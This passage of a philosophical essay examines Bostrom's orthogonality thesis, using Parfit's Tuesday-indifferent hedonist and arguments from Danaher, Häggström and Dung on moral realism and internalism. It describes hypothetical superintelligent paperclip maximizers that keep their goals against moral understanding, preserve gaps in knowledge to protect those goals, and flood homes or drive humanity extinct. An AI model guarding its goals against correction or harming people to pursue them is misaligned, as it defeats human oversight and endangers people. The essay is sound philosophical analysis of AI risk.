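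Podgorski reports a related argument from the philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden, who think that vulnerability to such schemes is a sign of irrationality only if the agent controls all the choices involved at a single time. Unless he can bind himself, the hedonist never does, because he controls the first trade on Sunday and the second on Tuesday. If he could settle both on Sunday, he would accept the first and refuse the second, and the trader would make only 0.5.

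Foresight doesn't protect everyone from exploitation. Wlodek Rabinowicz once argued that it would protect people with cyclical preferences, like the person whose preferences among apples, oranges and bananas form a circle. In 1997 he found a modified scheme that exploits even a far-sighted person with such preferences. He still doubts that being open to exploitation shows, by itself, that the preferences are irrational. The hedonist's preferences, however, are not cyclical. He can rank all his options consistently at any given moment, but his ranking changes from day to day.

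People often have preferences that change in much the same way. In one of Podgorski's examples, a person values tomorrow's pleasure half as much as today's, but values pleasure the day after tomorrow only a third less than tomorrow's. On Monday she prefers 10 units of pleasure on Wednesday, worth about 3.3 to her, to 6 units on Tuesday, worth 3. On Tuesday she changes her mind, because the 6 units are now worth the full 6 and the 10 units only 5. A trader could charge her for both switches. According to Podgorski, the evidence suggests that people discount the future in roughly this uneven way. Exploitable preferences are therefore compatible with human intelligence, at least, though Danaher could reply that he was talking about much greater skill.

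### Whether a good planner would remove the inconsistency

Bostrom's remark about the clever bookmaker, in section 2.3 of his paper, suggests that a good planner might not fix the inconsistency. Someone who never bets loses little by being inconsistent, and saves the mental effort of correcting it.

His point is about probabilities, not preferences, and it applies only partly to the hedonist. The hedonist could likewise refuse to deal with anyone who offers him trades involving Tuesdays, but he could still exploit himself. He might book a painful dental appointment for Tuesday because it is slightly cheaper, then panic on the day and pay the cancellation fee. Similar problems would arise regularly for anyone with his preferences who makes appointments, so he has a better reason to make his preferences consistent than a person who never bets has to make her probabilities consistent.

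Suppose the hedonist could rewrite his own preferences. On Sunday he has no reason to start caring about future Tuesdays. His plans fail because he will mind the pain when Tuesday arrives, so he would cure his inconsistency by making himself indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well. Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to keep its present final goals from changing supports the same conclusion. Danaher, by contrast, presumably expects a superb planner to end up caring about future Tuesdays as the rest of us do.

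Podgorski offers what may be a better version of the exploitation argument, on which the fault lies in what an agent endorses at a single time. This version holds that a person who now discounts the future by a certain rule must in some sense endorse following the same rule later, and that there is something wrong with endorsing a pattern of preferences that makes her exploitable. The hedonist does follow one rule all week: ignore pain on future Tuesdays. But he doesn't want to keep following it in a way that lets him mind the pain once it comes. Podgorski admits that "endorse" can't mean wanting to keep the preference or believing that it is rational, and leaves defenders of the argument to find another meaning.

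The trader also can't exploit a consistent version of the hedonist. Podgorski describes a man named Garfield who hates pain on Mondays, whether past, present or future. He would choose an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anesthetic on a Monday, and is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Because Garfield's attitude to a given day never changes, nobody can sell him a swap and then sell him its reversal. If his preference is irrational, the fault does not lead him to waste means.

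### Street's defense of the Tuesday-indifferent agent

The philosopher Sharon Street went further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she argues that a consistent agent of this kind is not obviously irrational. Richard Chappell criticizes her position in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two ways of imagining Parfit's man. In one, he is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so his preferences flip at midnight. His earlier selves scheme to make the Tuesday self suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to escape. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each week, which raises the separate question of whether the earlier selves are wronging that agent.

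Alternatively, the man might be indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too. Street calls this character Indy. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He still feels the pain but stays calm, so perhaps he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Once we picture this in detail, his willingness to schedule pain for Tuesdays seems fairly reasonable. In the trading example, he would pay the 0.5 on Sunday and nothing on Tuesday.

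Chappell replies that Indy seems reasonable because he is no longer an example of Tuesday indifference. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may therefore be based on a real difference in how the pain feels, and it is quite ordinary to prefer having pain when it won't make one suffer.

To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday, both produced by a machine that can create any experience. If necessary, the machine will make him believe the Tuesday is a Wednesday so that his detachment doesn't set in. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent, and no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that true Future-Tuesday Indifference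 is intuitively as irrational as ever.

A critic of Danaher might find no fault of planning in either choice, and the experience machine supports this. The agent who chooses the Tuesday session knows how much it will hurt, compares the two sessions accurately and gets what he wants. If Chappell is right about him, Parfit has a better case against Street, but Danaher has no better case against Bostrom, because the man is judged irrational for what he wants, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves that out.

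Danaher wrote that we have no idea whether a superintelligent agent could have Future-Tuesday Indifference, and probably won't until someone builds one. A programmer could easily build a very modest version by writing a scheduling program that picks the timetable with the least total expected pain, but counts pain on Tuesdays as zero. The program would search timetables as well as one that counted every day's pain. This shows that the preference needn't interfere with simple planning, but such a program can't reflect on the weights it gives to different days. Someone who shares Danaher's suspicion will say that a superintelligence could, and that its indifference would collapse when it did.

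### Why the example does not reach moral facts

Parfit's hedonist shows that someone can have an odd preference without holding a false belief or choosing his means badly, so an irrational person need not be unintelligent. The example's implications for morality are much less clear, because Parfit criticizes the hedonist for drawing an arbitrary line, and a person can be immoral without doing that.

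Parfit illustrates this with another character, who cares greatly about anyone living within a mile of his home and very little about people slightly farther away. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, since a few extra yards can't make a stranger's suffering matter less. But he says that a man who cares about nobody else at all, though deplorable, may not be irrational. A machine that ignored everyone's suffering equally would draw no arbitrary line between Tuesdays and Wednesdays or between neighbors and strangers. Parfit might still object to its goal of making paperclips, because he also thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But that objection wouldn't apply to a machine that ruthlessly pursued a worthwhile goal.

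Parfit later used a similar character against the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. As the philosopher T. R. Edward presents the argument from Parfit's 2011 book, someone who doesn't care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. The view implies that she has none, so the view is false. This argument is about which reasons people have, and it depends on the idea that she can have a reason to avoid agony she doesn't care about. A philosopher could therefore accept it, believe firmly in objective reasons, and still agree with Bostrom about what an intelligent agent might want.

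The realist who rejects the orthogonality thesis also believes that an agent who understood such reasons would start to care. Parfit's example doesn't test this, because he stipulates that the hedonist's indifference is "a bare fact". He says that the man knows all about the pain, the calendar and his own identity, but not whether the man also knows that its being Tuesday is no reason to prefer agony. The realist will ask how such a good reasoner could have missed this or, if he does know it, how he can remain unmoved.

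## The moral realist's objection and the paper's conditional reply

The realist can ask the same two questions about morality. How could a superintelligence fail to see that its goal was wrong, and if it did see this, how could it carry on? Danaher turned these doubts into an explicit argument in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, which he called the motivating-belief objection. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

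1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act on accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals, allow others and require others.
5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that something prevents it from having certain final goals.

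Danaher found much of this argument sensible. He thought that having more accurate beliefs is part of being more intelligent, and that ruling out certain goals is part of what morality does. He allowed that accurate moral beliefs might permit everything, but thought this unlikely. He saw step 2 as the obvious weak point, because followers of Hume deny that beliefs alone can motivate anyone.

Another problem, which Danaher didn't discuss, is that his conclusion is only about what is likely, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. A later forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, has the same limitation. It argues that if there are moral facts, greater intelligence tends to bring true moral beliefs, so superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. It targets Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on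 an agent's final goals. A strong correlation between intelligence and morality might well count against that claim, but Bostrom could accept such a correlation.

Danaher's argument also shows at most that the agent would be motivated to act morally, and a stronger motive could still override that one. To rule out a paperclip maximizer, the realist must show that the moral motive would always outweigh the others.

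### The three premises

A version of the objection strong enough to contradict Bostrom needs three premises. The first is moral realism. The second, the comprehension premise, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would grasp the moral facts. The third, the motivation premise, is that an agent who grasps the moral facts must act on them, whatever its other goals. If all three are true, and morality forbids turning people into paperclips, then a sufficiently intelligent machine that was doing so would learn that it was wrong and would have to stop.

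The objection fails if any of its three premises is false. If moral realism is false, there are no objective moral facts for the other two premises to describe, so the table gives that case a single row.

| Realism | Comprehension premise | Motivation premise | What follows for the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Threatened: great intelligence excludes immoral final goals |
| True | True | False | Not threatened: a machine could know that its goal is wrong and pursue it anyway |
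| True | False | True | Not threatened: a machine could pursue a wrong goal because it never grasped that it was wrong |
| True | False | False | Not threatened: a machine might not grasp the facts, and might ignore them if it did |
| False | – | – | Not threatened: there are no moral facts to grasp |

"Not threatened" means only that this objection fails. The thesis could still be false for another reason, and an opponent doesn't have to be a realist. Danaher's 2012 argument mentions accurate moral beliefs but not realism, and a constructivist like him could say that such beliefs are accurate about facts that result from practical reasoning itself. He brought in realism in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, where he said it makes for a particularly powerful version of the objection. He also considered the opposite possibility, that nothing is really worth pursuing and that this becomes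 more obvious as intelligence increases. That would support something close to orthogonality, because a superintelligence would find no goal that reason required or excluded.

Before discussing moral realism, Bostrom suggests three ways the thesis might hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate on their own. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, which would make the motivation premise false. A highly intelligent agent might not acquire the motivating beliefs, which would make the comprehension premise false if those beliefs are the moral ones. Or it might be possible to build a mind that has nothing like human beliefs or desires but can pursue any goal its makers choose.

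Danaher was unimpressed by the alien mind because Bostrom simply supposes that it could have any goal, which is the claim Bostrom was trying to defend. Danaher also doubted that other desires could always override a moral belief, because he thought such a belief provides a decisive reason to act. A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's later book on the subject, thought the appeal to overriding desires conceded very little to Hume's opponents, because we can only measure a motive's strength against other motives. If other desires can always override moral beliefs, then those beliefs motivate only weakly, and Hume, though wrong, would be close enough to right for Bostrom's purposes.

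### Häggström's "Tall Order"

The mathematician Olle Häggström examined moral realism's threat to the orthogonality thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He returned to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a reply to two philosophers who think the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. He says in the reply that realism is not enough to make a superintelligence behave morally, because moral cognitivism and moral internalism must also hold, each in a suitable form. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true.

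Häggström uses "cognitivism" to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the objectively true morality is. Philosophers normally use the word for the view that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. Someone who thinks every moral statement is false is a cognitivist in the usual sense, because only a statement that makes a claim can be false. Someone else might think there are moral truths but nobody could discover them. Both would reject what Häggström calls cognitivism, which is close to the comprehension premise. His internalism is also stronger than the usual kind. Under it, an agent who knows the true morality is compelled to act on it, as in the motivation premise.

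Dung restates the conditions as realism, internalism and the denial of moral skepticism. This avoids the confusing word, but it makes the condition about knowledge sound easier to meet than it is. Denying skepticism means saying that moral truths can be known, and an agent may not know everything that can be known. Many brilliant people, for example, have never learned the names in the Oslo telephone directory, although they could. The realist needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would in fact find out what morality requires.

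Häggström also admits that the Tall Order exposes a circularity in one of his arguments. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". But this answer assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal of making paperclips and nothing else, which someone who accepts the Tall Order denies.

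Even if the Tall Order were true, and the orthogonality thesis therefore false, a superintelligence might still drive humanity extinct. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### What Bostrom grants and what he assumes

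Bostrom begins his three-sentence reply to the realist by supposing that there are objective moral facts "that any fully rational agent would comprehend". This grants realism but not the comprehension premise, which is about sufficiently intelligent agents rather than fully rational ones. He has just used Parfit's hedonist to argue that someone can be very intelligent without being fully rational, so he can make this concession without accepting that a superintelligence would understand morality.

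Bostrom then supposes that moral facts are intrinsically motivating, so that anybody who fully comprehends them necessarily has some motivation to comply. He concedes more here than many internalists claim. According to Yudkowsky, modern internalists mostly hold something like the view that when I call an act right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. That view doesn't imply that the act's being right would motivate a machine. Orthogonality conflicts instead with the view that what is right must motivate every being that understands it. Yudkowsky calls this "universalist moral internalism" because he knew of no standard name for it. Bostrom seems to grant this view when he writes "anybody".

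Bostrom doesn't fully grant the motivation premise, because an agent can have a motive and act against it. But his reply doesn't rely on this, and would work equally well if agents always acted on their moral motives.

Having supposed all this, Bostrom says that the thesis "could still be true if" an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking either some other part of "rationality proper" or a faculty needed to fully comprehend the moral facts. An agent that lacks part of rationality proper is not fully rational, so Bostrom's suppositions don't imply that it would comprehend the moral facts. An agent that can't fully comprehend them need not be motivated by them. In both cases, the reply works only if the agent fails to fully comprehend the moral facts, since an agent that fully comprehended them would be motivated by them even if it were not fully rational.

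Bostrom's defense is therefore conditional. The thesis can survive both realism and internalism if perfect means-end skill can exist without moral understanding. This conditional claim seems right, but the realist denies that the condition holds, and Bostrom doesn't argue for it in this passage. His definition of intelligence doesn't mention moral understanding, but that doesn't show that the skill is possible without it.

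Whether this is a serious weakness depends partly on who has the burden of proof. When the realist claims that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible, Bostrom can fairly answer by pointing out a possibility she hasn't excluded. But he also asserts the thesis himself and draws conclusions from it about the dangers of AI. If he grants that moral understanding would motivate any agent, and that this motive would always outweigh its other motives, then a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible only if something can be superintelligent without that understanding. His thesis would then require this unargued assumption to be true, not merely unrefuted.

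Bostrom's main reply treats moral understanding as separate from instrumental rationality, so an agent could lack it and still be perfect at finding means to its ends. The sentence in parentheses, about agents that are superintelligent without "full instrumental rationality in every domain", provides a fallback. Even if perfect instrumental rationality includes moral understanding, an agent with a gap in that one domain could still be far more intelligent than any human.

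Bostrom's later remarks on cognitive enhancement suggest why the gap in moral understanding might last. He says that an agent might not value knowledge for its own sake, and adds in a note that, in standard models, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to fill a gap that never reduced the number of paperclips it made. It might even want to keep the gap if it suspected that moral understanding would make it stop making paperclips.

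### Whether the condition excludes too much

A critic can accept Bostrom's conditional reply and still think it saves much less of the thesis than he implies. Suppose that moral truths motivate whoever understands them, and that human behavior depends on these truths so closely that nobody could predict it well without understanding them. People would resist a machine that was turning the world into paperclips, and the machine would have to predict their resistance to plan around it. In learning to do so, it would come to understand morality, and that understanding would make it stop.

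On this argument, an agent without moral understanding could excel only at goals that don't require it to predict people. Its project would have to be too small for anyone to notice or so remote that people would find out too late, unless the agent was already so powerful that nothing people did could make a difference. Much of the region of Bostrom's graph that combines superintelligence with goals harmful to humans would then be empty, and the words "more or less" in his thesis could hardly cover so large an exception.

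The best reply is that the machine needs to know what people believe about right and wrong, and it can know this without knowing whether they are correct. An atheist historian can predict which days a medieval village will fast. Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness. A universalist internalist could insist that this machine doesn't truly understand goodness, but that wouldn't make it worse at prediction. Bostrom's wording allows for such a machine, because he supposes only that anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts is motivated to act on them.

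The realist might answer that people's moral beliefs partly respond to the moral facts. If so, the easiest way to predict what thoughtful people will conclude about a new moral question could be to work out the answer, just as the easiest way to predict a careful accountant's total is to add up the figures. This would give a machine some reason to investigate morality. But it wouldn't show that the machine had to treat the answer as more than a forecast of what people will believe, and a machine that people couldn't stop would have little need for that forecast.

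Moral facts might also exclude some goals without excluding nearly all of them. In a picture that Häggström credits to Armstrong, a superintelligence revises its final goal from time to time and may eventually settle on one. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only on the one that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. The truth might lie in between, with a limited number of goals the machine could settle on. Designers would then have less freedom than the thesis suggests, and would have to start the machine with a goal that led to an acceptable one.

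Another objection concerns the parenthesis. Bostrom states the thesis for more or less any level of intelligence, and the highest level would presumably include full instrumental rationality in every domain. If he can exclude any domain where rationality would conflict with the agent's goal, he seems to save the thesis by narrowing what counts as intelligence, and the same method could make any goal compatible with "intelligence."

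Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence must be far better than humans but need not be perfect. Armstrong, in his restatement of the thesis, claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, and he judges intelligence by whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. A machine that surpassed every human at research, persuasion and planning would pass this test despite a gap in its moral understanding, unless the gap made it much worse at achieving its goals. In that case, Bostrom could not fairly ignore the gap.

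The complaint is still right about perfect agents. If perfect means-end skill includes moral understanding, and moral understanding always prevails, then no perfect agent would harm everyone to make paperclips, and the thesis would be false at the top of the intelligence axis. Bostrom could count this as another exception allowed by the words "more or less". The exception would offer little reassurance, since an imperfect machine could still be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

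### Acting without knowing the answer

Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't think his doubts justify ignoring it, and he recommends assigning it some probability between zero and one. A survey can't supply this probability, but Dung reports that in 2020 about 65% of specialists in the theory of morality favored realism and 41% favored internalism. One can't simply multiply these shares because, as Dung notes, realists are probably more likely than others to be externalists. The survey question was also about a weaker internalism than the objection requires.

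Suppose someone gives realism a probability of 0.65, the motivation premise 0.4 if realism is true, and the comprehension premise 0.5 if both of the others are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.13. If she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% when the objection fails and at zero when it succeeds, her overall estimate is 0.87 × 10%, or 8.7%. The objection lowers her estimate only slightly, and even this assumes that the true morality would require a superintelligence to spare us. Someone much more confident in the three premises would get a much lower estimate, but it would reach zero only if she were certain of all three.

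Danaher came to a similar view in his 2014 post. Two years earlier, he had treated accurate belief as practically part of the definition of intelligence, but now he accepted that an agent might get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. Bostrom had said only that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in the domains we might like, and Danaher called this "a harder claim to defeat". He still expected a staunch realist to insist that moral beliefs would override other goals, and he was inclined to accept some version of the objection himself. But he thought there were decent arguments against both realism and internalism. He concluded that we should probably proceed for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, given that uncertainty and the possible dangers. A committed realist could take the same advice, because even a small chance of being wrong about something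 dangerous can justify caution.

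## Whether moral belief must change what an agent pursues

The motivation premise conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation. If that theory is right, a machine that wants only paperclips would go on making them even after learning that its goal is wrong, because it has no desire to do what is right.

Bostrom thinks the Humean theory, that every action needs a desire, would support his thesis by "undercutting one possible objection to it". It could do little more than that, because it leaves open which desires an intelligent mind could have. A Humean could consistently think that every mind above a certain level of intelligence wants knowledge or company. Bostrom would still need his separate argument that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

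He also has good reason not to depend on Hume, because the dispute is still open. One of the more sophisticated Humean arguments discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so it should change when it conflicts with the facts. A desire instead moves a person to change the world to match it. A single state that did both jobs would apparently have to give way to the facts and also persist in spite of them. Opponents reply that the two jobs can concern different things. Someone might, in the same state of mind, believe that her town ought to have a hospital and want it to have one. Humeans also point out that some people who agree that they have a duty to support famine relief don't donate. But those people may have some motive to give and stronger motives for keeping their money.

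Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right about every mind. Hume's theory is that beliefs never motivate on their own, so it is false if they sometimes do. The realist's objection requires more than that, because moral beliefs would have to move every possible mind that has them, and move it decisively. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, describe philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Russ Shafer-Landau, who think that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but deny that there is any informative general condition under which they must. If these philosophers are right, Hume is wrong, but a superintelligence could still understand morality and ignore it.

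### Desires strong enough to override a moral belief

Bostrom's first fallback was that an agent's standing desires might override any motivation its beliefs produced. Danaher doubted this in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* because he thought a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act.

The step from a decisive reason to a decisive motive is doubtful, though. A smoker can be certain that she has decisive reason to quit and still light a cigarette. Danaher might answer that a better reasoner wouldn't have this failing. But it looks like a failing partly because smoking works against her desire to be healthy. A paperclip maximizer that overrides its moral beliefs gets what it wants most. If this is also a failing, it is a failing of thick rationality, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't cover.

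The participant in *Superintelligence 9* who thought that this fallback concedes very little to Hume's opponents also accused Bostrom of "splitting hairs" by distancing his thesis from Hume. The participant suggested restating Hume's view without the words "belief" and "value", as the claim that the thoughts that predict what will happen are separate from the thoughts that make an agent act on those predictions. Bostrom's further suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs then sounds much like Hume's view.

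The distinction seems worth keeping in the case of overriding desires. Moral beliefs might outweigh nearly everything humans want, in which case Hume would be badly wrong about us. But they might still lose to a desire that engineers had made far stronger than any human one. Bostrom only needs such a desire to be possible. To rule it out, the realist has to hold that a moral belief outweighs desires of any strength, and then explain where this unlimited strength comes from.

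### A mind without beliefs or desires

Bostrom's alien mind, for which he suggests the more neutral name "optimization process", would have nothing that clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire. It would therefore have no moral beliefs to motivate it, so a theory about what moral beliefs do wouldn't apply to it.

As Danaher complained, Bostrom simply supposes that such a system could have any goal, so the fallback gives the thesis no independent support. At most, it shows that the realist's objection uses concepts from human psychology, which she must show apply to other minds. Danaher was milder in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, where he guessed that such a system was possible, though he found it hard to imagine, especially since it is unclear what counts as an analogue of a belief or desire.

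Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the fallback harder to use. An intelligent system has to be good at prediction, so it needs internal states that change in response to evidence, and responding to evidence is a large part of what makes a state a belief. If the system also has a final goal, something in it must steer events toward that goal, much as a desire would. Natural selection produced the eye without either kind of state, but it isn't intelligent in Bostrom's sense because it doesn't make predictions.

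Perhaps he has in mind a system whose parts all both predict and steer, so that nobody could pick out its beliefs. Such a system may be possible, but if the same parts do both jobs, it is less obvious that its predictions could improve without affecting its goal.

### How strong the moral motive has to be

Philosophers use the term "strong internalism" in several ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the traditional usage, it means that moral judgment motivates without a separate desire. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, it means that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, even if self-interest outweighs it. The realist's objection needs a stronger form of internalism than either of these, on which the moral motive always outweighs other motives. Weak internalism, by contrast, allows other motives to outweigh the moral one.

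A machine that wants only paperclips is choosing where to build a dam to power its factory. Forty families live in one valley, and the other valley is empty. The machine comes to judge that flooding the families' homes would be wrong, and, as weak internalism requires, this gives it some motive not to do it. The motive is strong enough that the machine would give up 1,000 paperclips to avoid the wrong, but no more. If building in the empty valley would mean 600 fewer paperclips, the machine builds there, but if it would mean 50,000 fewer, the machine floods the homes, knowing that this is wrong.

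Later the machine judges that its whole devotion to paperclips is wrong, and it considers rewriting its goal. Even if this judgment motivates it much more strongly, as much as a million paperclips would, rewriting the goal would mean billions fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. It has made no mistake about morality or about how to achieve its goal.

The moral motive does have some effect, since a machine like this would spare people whenever doing so barely reduced its paperclip production. It also creates a small problem for Bostrom. If the machine avoids wrongdoing for its own sake, it has a second final goal, however slight. So if weak internalism holds for every possible mind, and every superintelligence grasps the moral facts, no superintelligence could have paperclips as its *only* final goal. Bostrom can probably treat this as another exception covered by the "more or less" in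 his thesis, because a machine with so weak a moral motive would behave almost exactly like one with none.

The strong form is famously Plato's, at least as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him. On Mackie's reading, Plato thought that anyone who knew what goodness was would pursue it, whatever else they wanted, which is why he would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Mackie thought that objective values would have to be like this and concluded that there were none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping what morality requires produces an overriding motive. A realist doesn't have to accept it either, because she can say that moral facts are real and that people sometimes defy them. Many of the philosophers who favor internalism in surveys presumably have the weak form in mind, so the survey figures support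 the realist's objection less than they seem to.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also says that moral laws differ from physical laws because we can break moral laws, and that this is why praise and blame apply to us. If genuine moral agents can break moral laws, an AI could be a genuine moral agent and still break them.

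### Dung on the link between intelligence and moral thinking

Dung's article in *Analysis* defends the thesis against two arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral. The first is that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as reasoning in general, so a system that surpassed us in every other field should surpass us in ethics too. The second, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same and see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

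Dung also considers a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung notes that this is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But if Railton is right, such a system would be unlikely, which would weaken the case for worrying about it.

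In a summary for a wider audience, Dung gives a historical example, which he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most of the outstanding ones soon left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, which makes the example weaker evidence. Dung also counts the physicist Werner Heisenberg among the exceptions, and exceptions matter a great deal to a thesis about what is possible.

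Dung's main reply is that Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers without caring about any of it. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Dung compares it to a football player whose goal is for his team to win. If he lost that goal, he might join the other side, so losing it would be bad by the goal's own standard.

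Dung's reply to the realist is bolder than Bostrom's, which works only if the machine doesn't fully comprehend the moral facts. Dung allows that the machine might reason about morality as well as anyone could. But his reply assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only by serving the goals it already has. He states this assumption, which is close to the Humean theory, as a condition. An opponent who thinks moral understanding can create a motive directly will reject it, as she rejected Fox and Shulman's similar argument.

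Humans seem to revise their final goals after reflection, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might be different. One is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. A critic could reply that hunger strikers still feel hungry, but their convictions outweigh the hunger, sometimes until they die. If moral beliefs could outweigh a machine's drive to make paperclips in the same way, people would be safe even though the machine kept its goal.

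Dung's other explanation relies on his point about reinforcement learning, which suggests that training fixes the goals of many current AI systems independently of their reasoning. He admits that this may not extend to systems trained in other ways. For example, some philosophers doubt that a system trained purely on labeled examples has goals at all.

He thinks a successful critic would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's proposal might begin to show this, if responding to moral features includes caring about them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a related objection, that classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are independent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the expected utility formula as proof that they are, but it doesn't identify an ability that a paperclip maximizer couldn't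 learn.

### Dung on realism and internalism

The second argument that Dung answers combines realism, internalism and the claim that moral truths can be known. He takes it from Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. He makes his task harder by assuming what he calls a strong version of internalism, which allows no exceptions, even for depression or irrationality. This version still doesn't require the moral motive to outweigh the agent's other motives.

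Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. Björklund and colleagues report an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but this is because we don't call something a planet unless it orbits a star, not because planets have a special nature that forces them into orbit. Similarly, we might call a thought a moral judgment only if some motivation accompanied it.

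Internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she advises. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or doesn't really have the concept. Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its statement wasn't a genuine moral judgment, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

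Some evidence shows how ordinary people use the concept. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund told 176 people, almost all of them students, about a woman named Anna who watches a program about a famine and has no motivation to give money. They asked whether she could still think that she is morally required to give. In the basic version of the story, 76% said yes, as did 79% when Anna was described as mentally healthy, but only 42% did when she was described as a psychopath. In an earlier study by Shaun Nichols, however, most respondents thought that psychopaths could understand moral requirements. The two studies asked different questions, so people may distinguish between understanding a requirement and thinking oneself bound by it. Dung's machine could understand a moral requirement without thinking itself bound by it.

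These studies don't show what a superintelligence would do, but Dung's argument doesn't require that. If someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it, the machine can judge that killing is wrong and still kill, and if that is impossible, the machine can kill without making the judgment.

His reply is less convincing against philosophers who think moral belief has a special nature. John McDowell and others hold that a person with enough moral discernment sees what is right and is thereby moved to do it. On their view, someone who remains unmoved has failed to see something. Dung says the amoralist's failure to make genuine moral judgments has nothing to do with her intelligence, but a failure to see something sounds like a fault that greater intelligence might correct.

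Dung could ask what kind of intelligence would correct it. If moral discernment takes more than prediction and planning, a machine might be fully capable of both and still lack it. The realist therefore faces a trade-off, because the more she takes understanding morality to involve being motivated by it, the less obvious it is that intelligence alone would bring that understanding.

Some later work also treats moral reasoning and moral motivation as separate. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that to be credited with an ethics of its own, an AI must be able to derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Because reasoning and intention are separate conditions, a machine could presumably meet the first without the second. But Lu offers the conditions as a working proposal, so they don't show that an agent at the highest levels of intelligence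 could have one ability without the other.

### What the definition contributes

Bostrom's defense of the orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence. If "intelligence" meant thick rationality, a machine that knew its goal was wrong and kept it might count as less than fully intelligent for that reason alone. Bostrom could not then defend the thesis by appealing to the Humean theory or to overriding desires.

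Defining intelligence as instrumental rationality doesn't show that an agent's moral beliefs can leave its goals unchanged. If Plato, as Mackie describes him, was right, a machine that fully understood goodness would stop making paperclips, however narrowly we defined its intelligence. To deny this, Bostrom or Dung needs a further claim about motivation, such as that some desires can outweigh any moral belief.

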